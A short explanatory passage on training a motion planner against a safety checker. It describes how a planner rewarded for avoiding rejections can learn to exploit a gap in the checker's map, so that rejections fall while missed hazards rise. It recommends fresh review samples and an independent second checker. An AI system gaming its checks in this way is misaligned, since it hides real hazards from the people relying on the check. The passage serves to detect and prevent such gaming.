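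Using the same verdicts to train the planner and to judge it can hide the checker's mistakes. Suppose the checker's map omits a low barrier, so the checker accepts commands that take the machine too close to it. If training rewards the planner for avoiding rejections, the planner may favour those commands. Rejections would then fall while missed hazards rose. After each round of training, the team should therefore review a new sample of accepted commands and run a second checker that played no part in the training, preferably one that doesn't use the same map.
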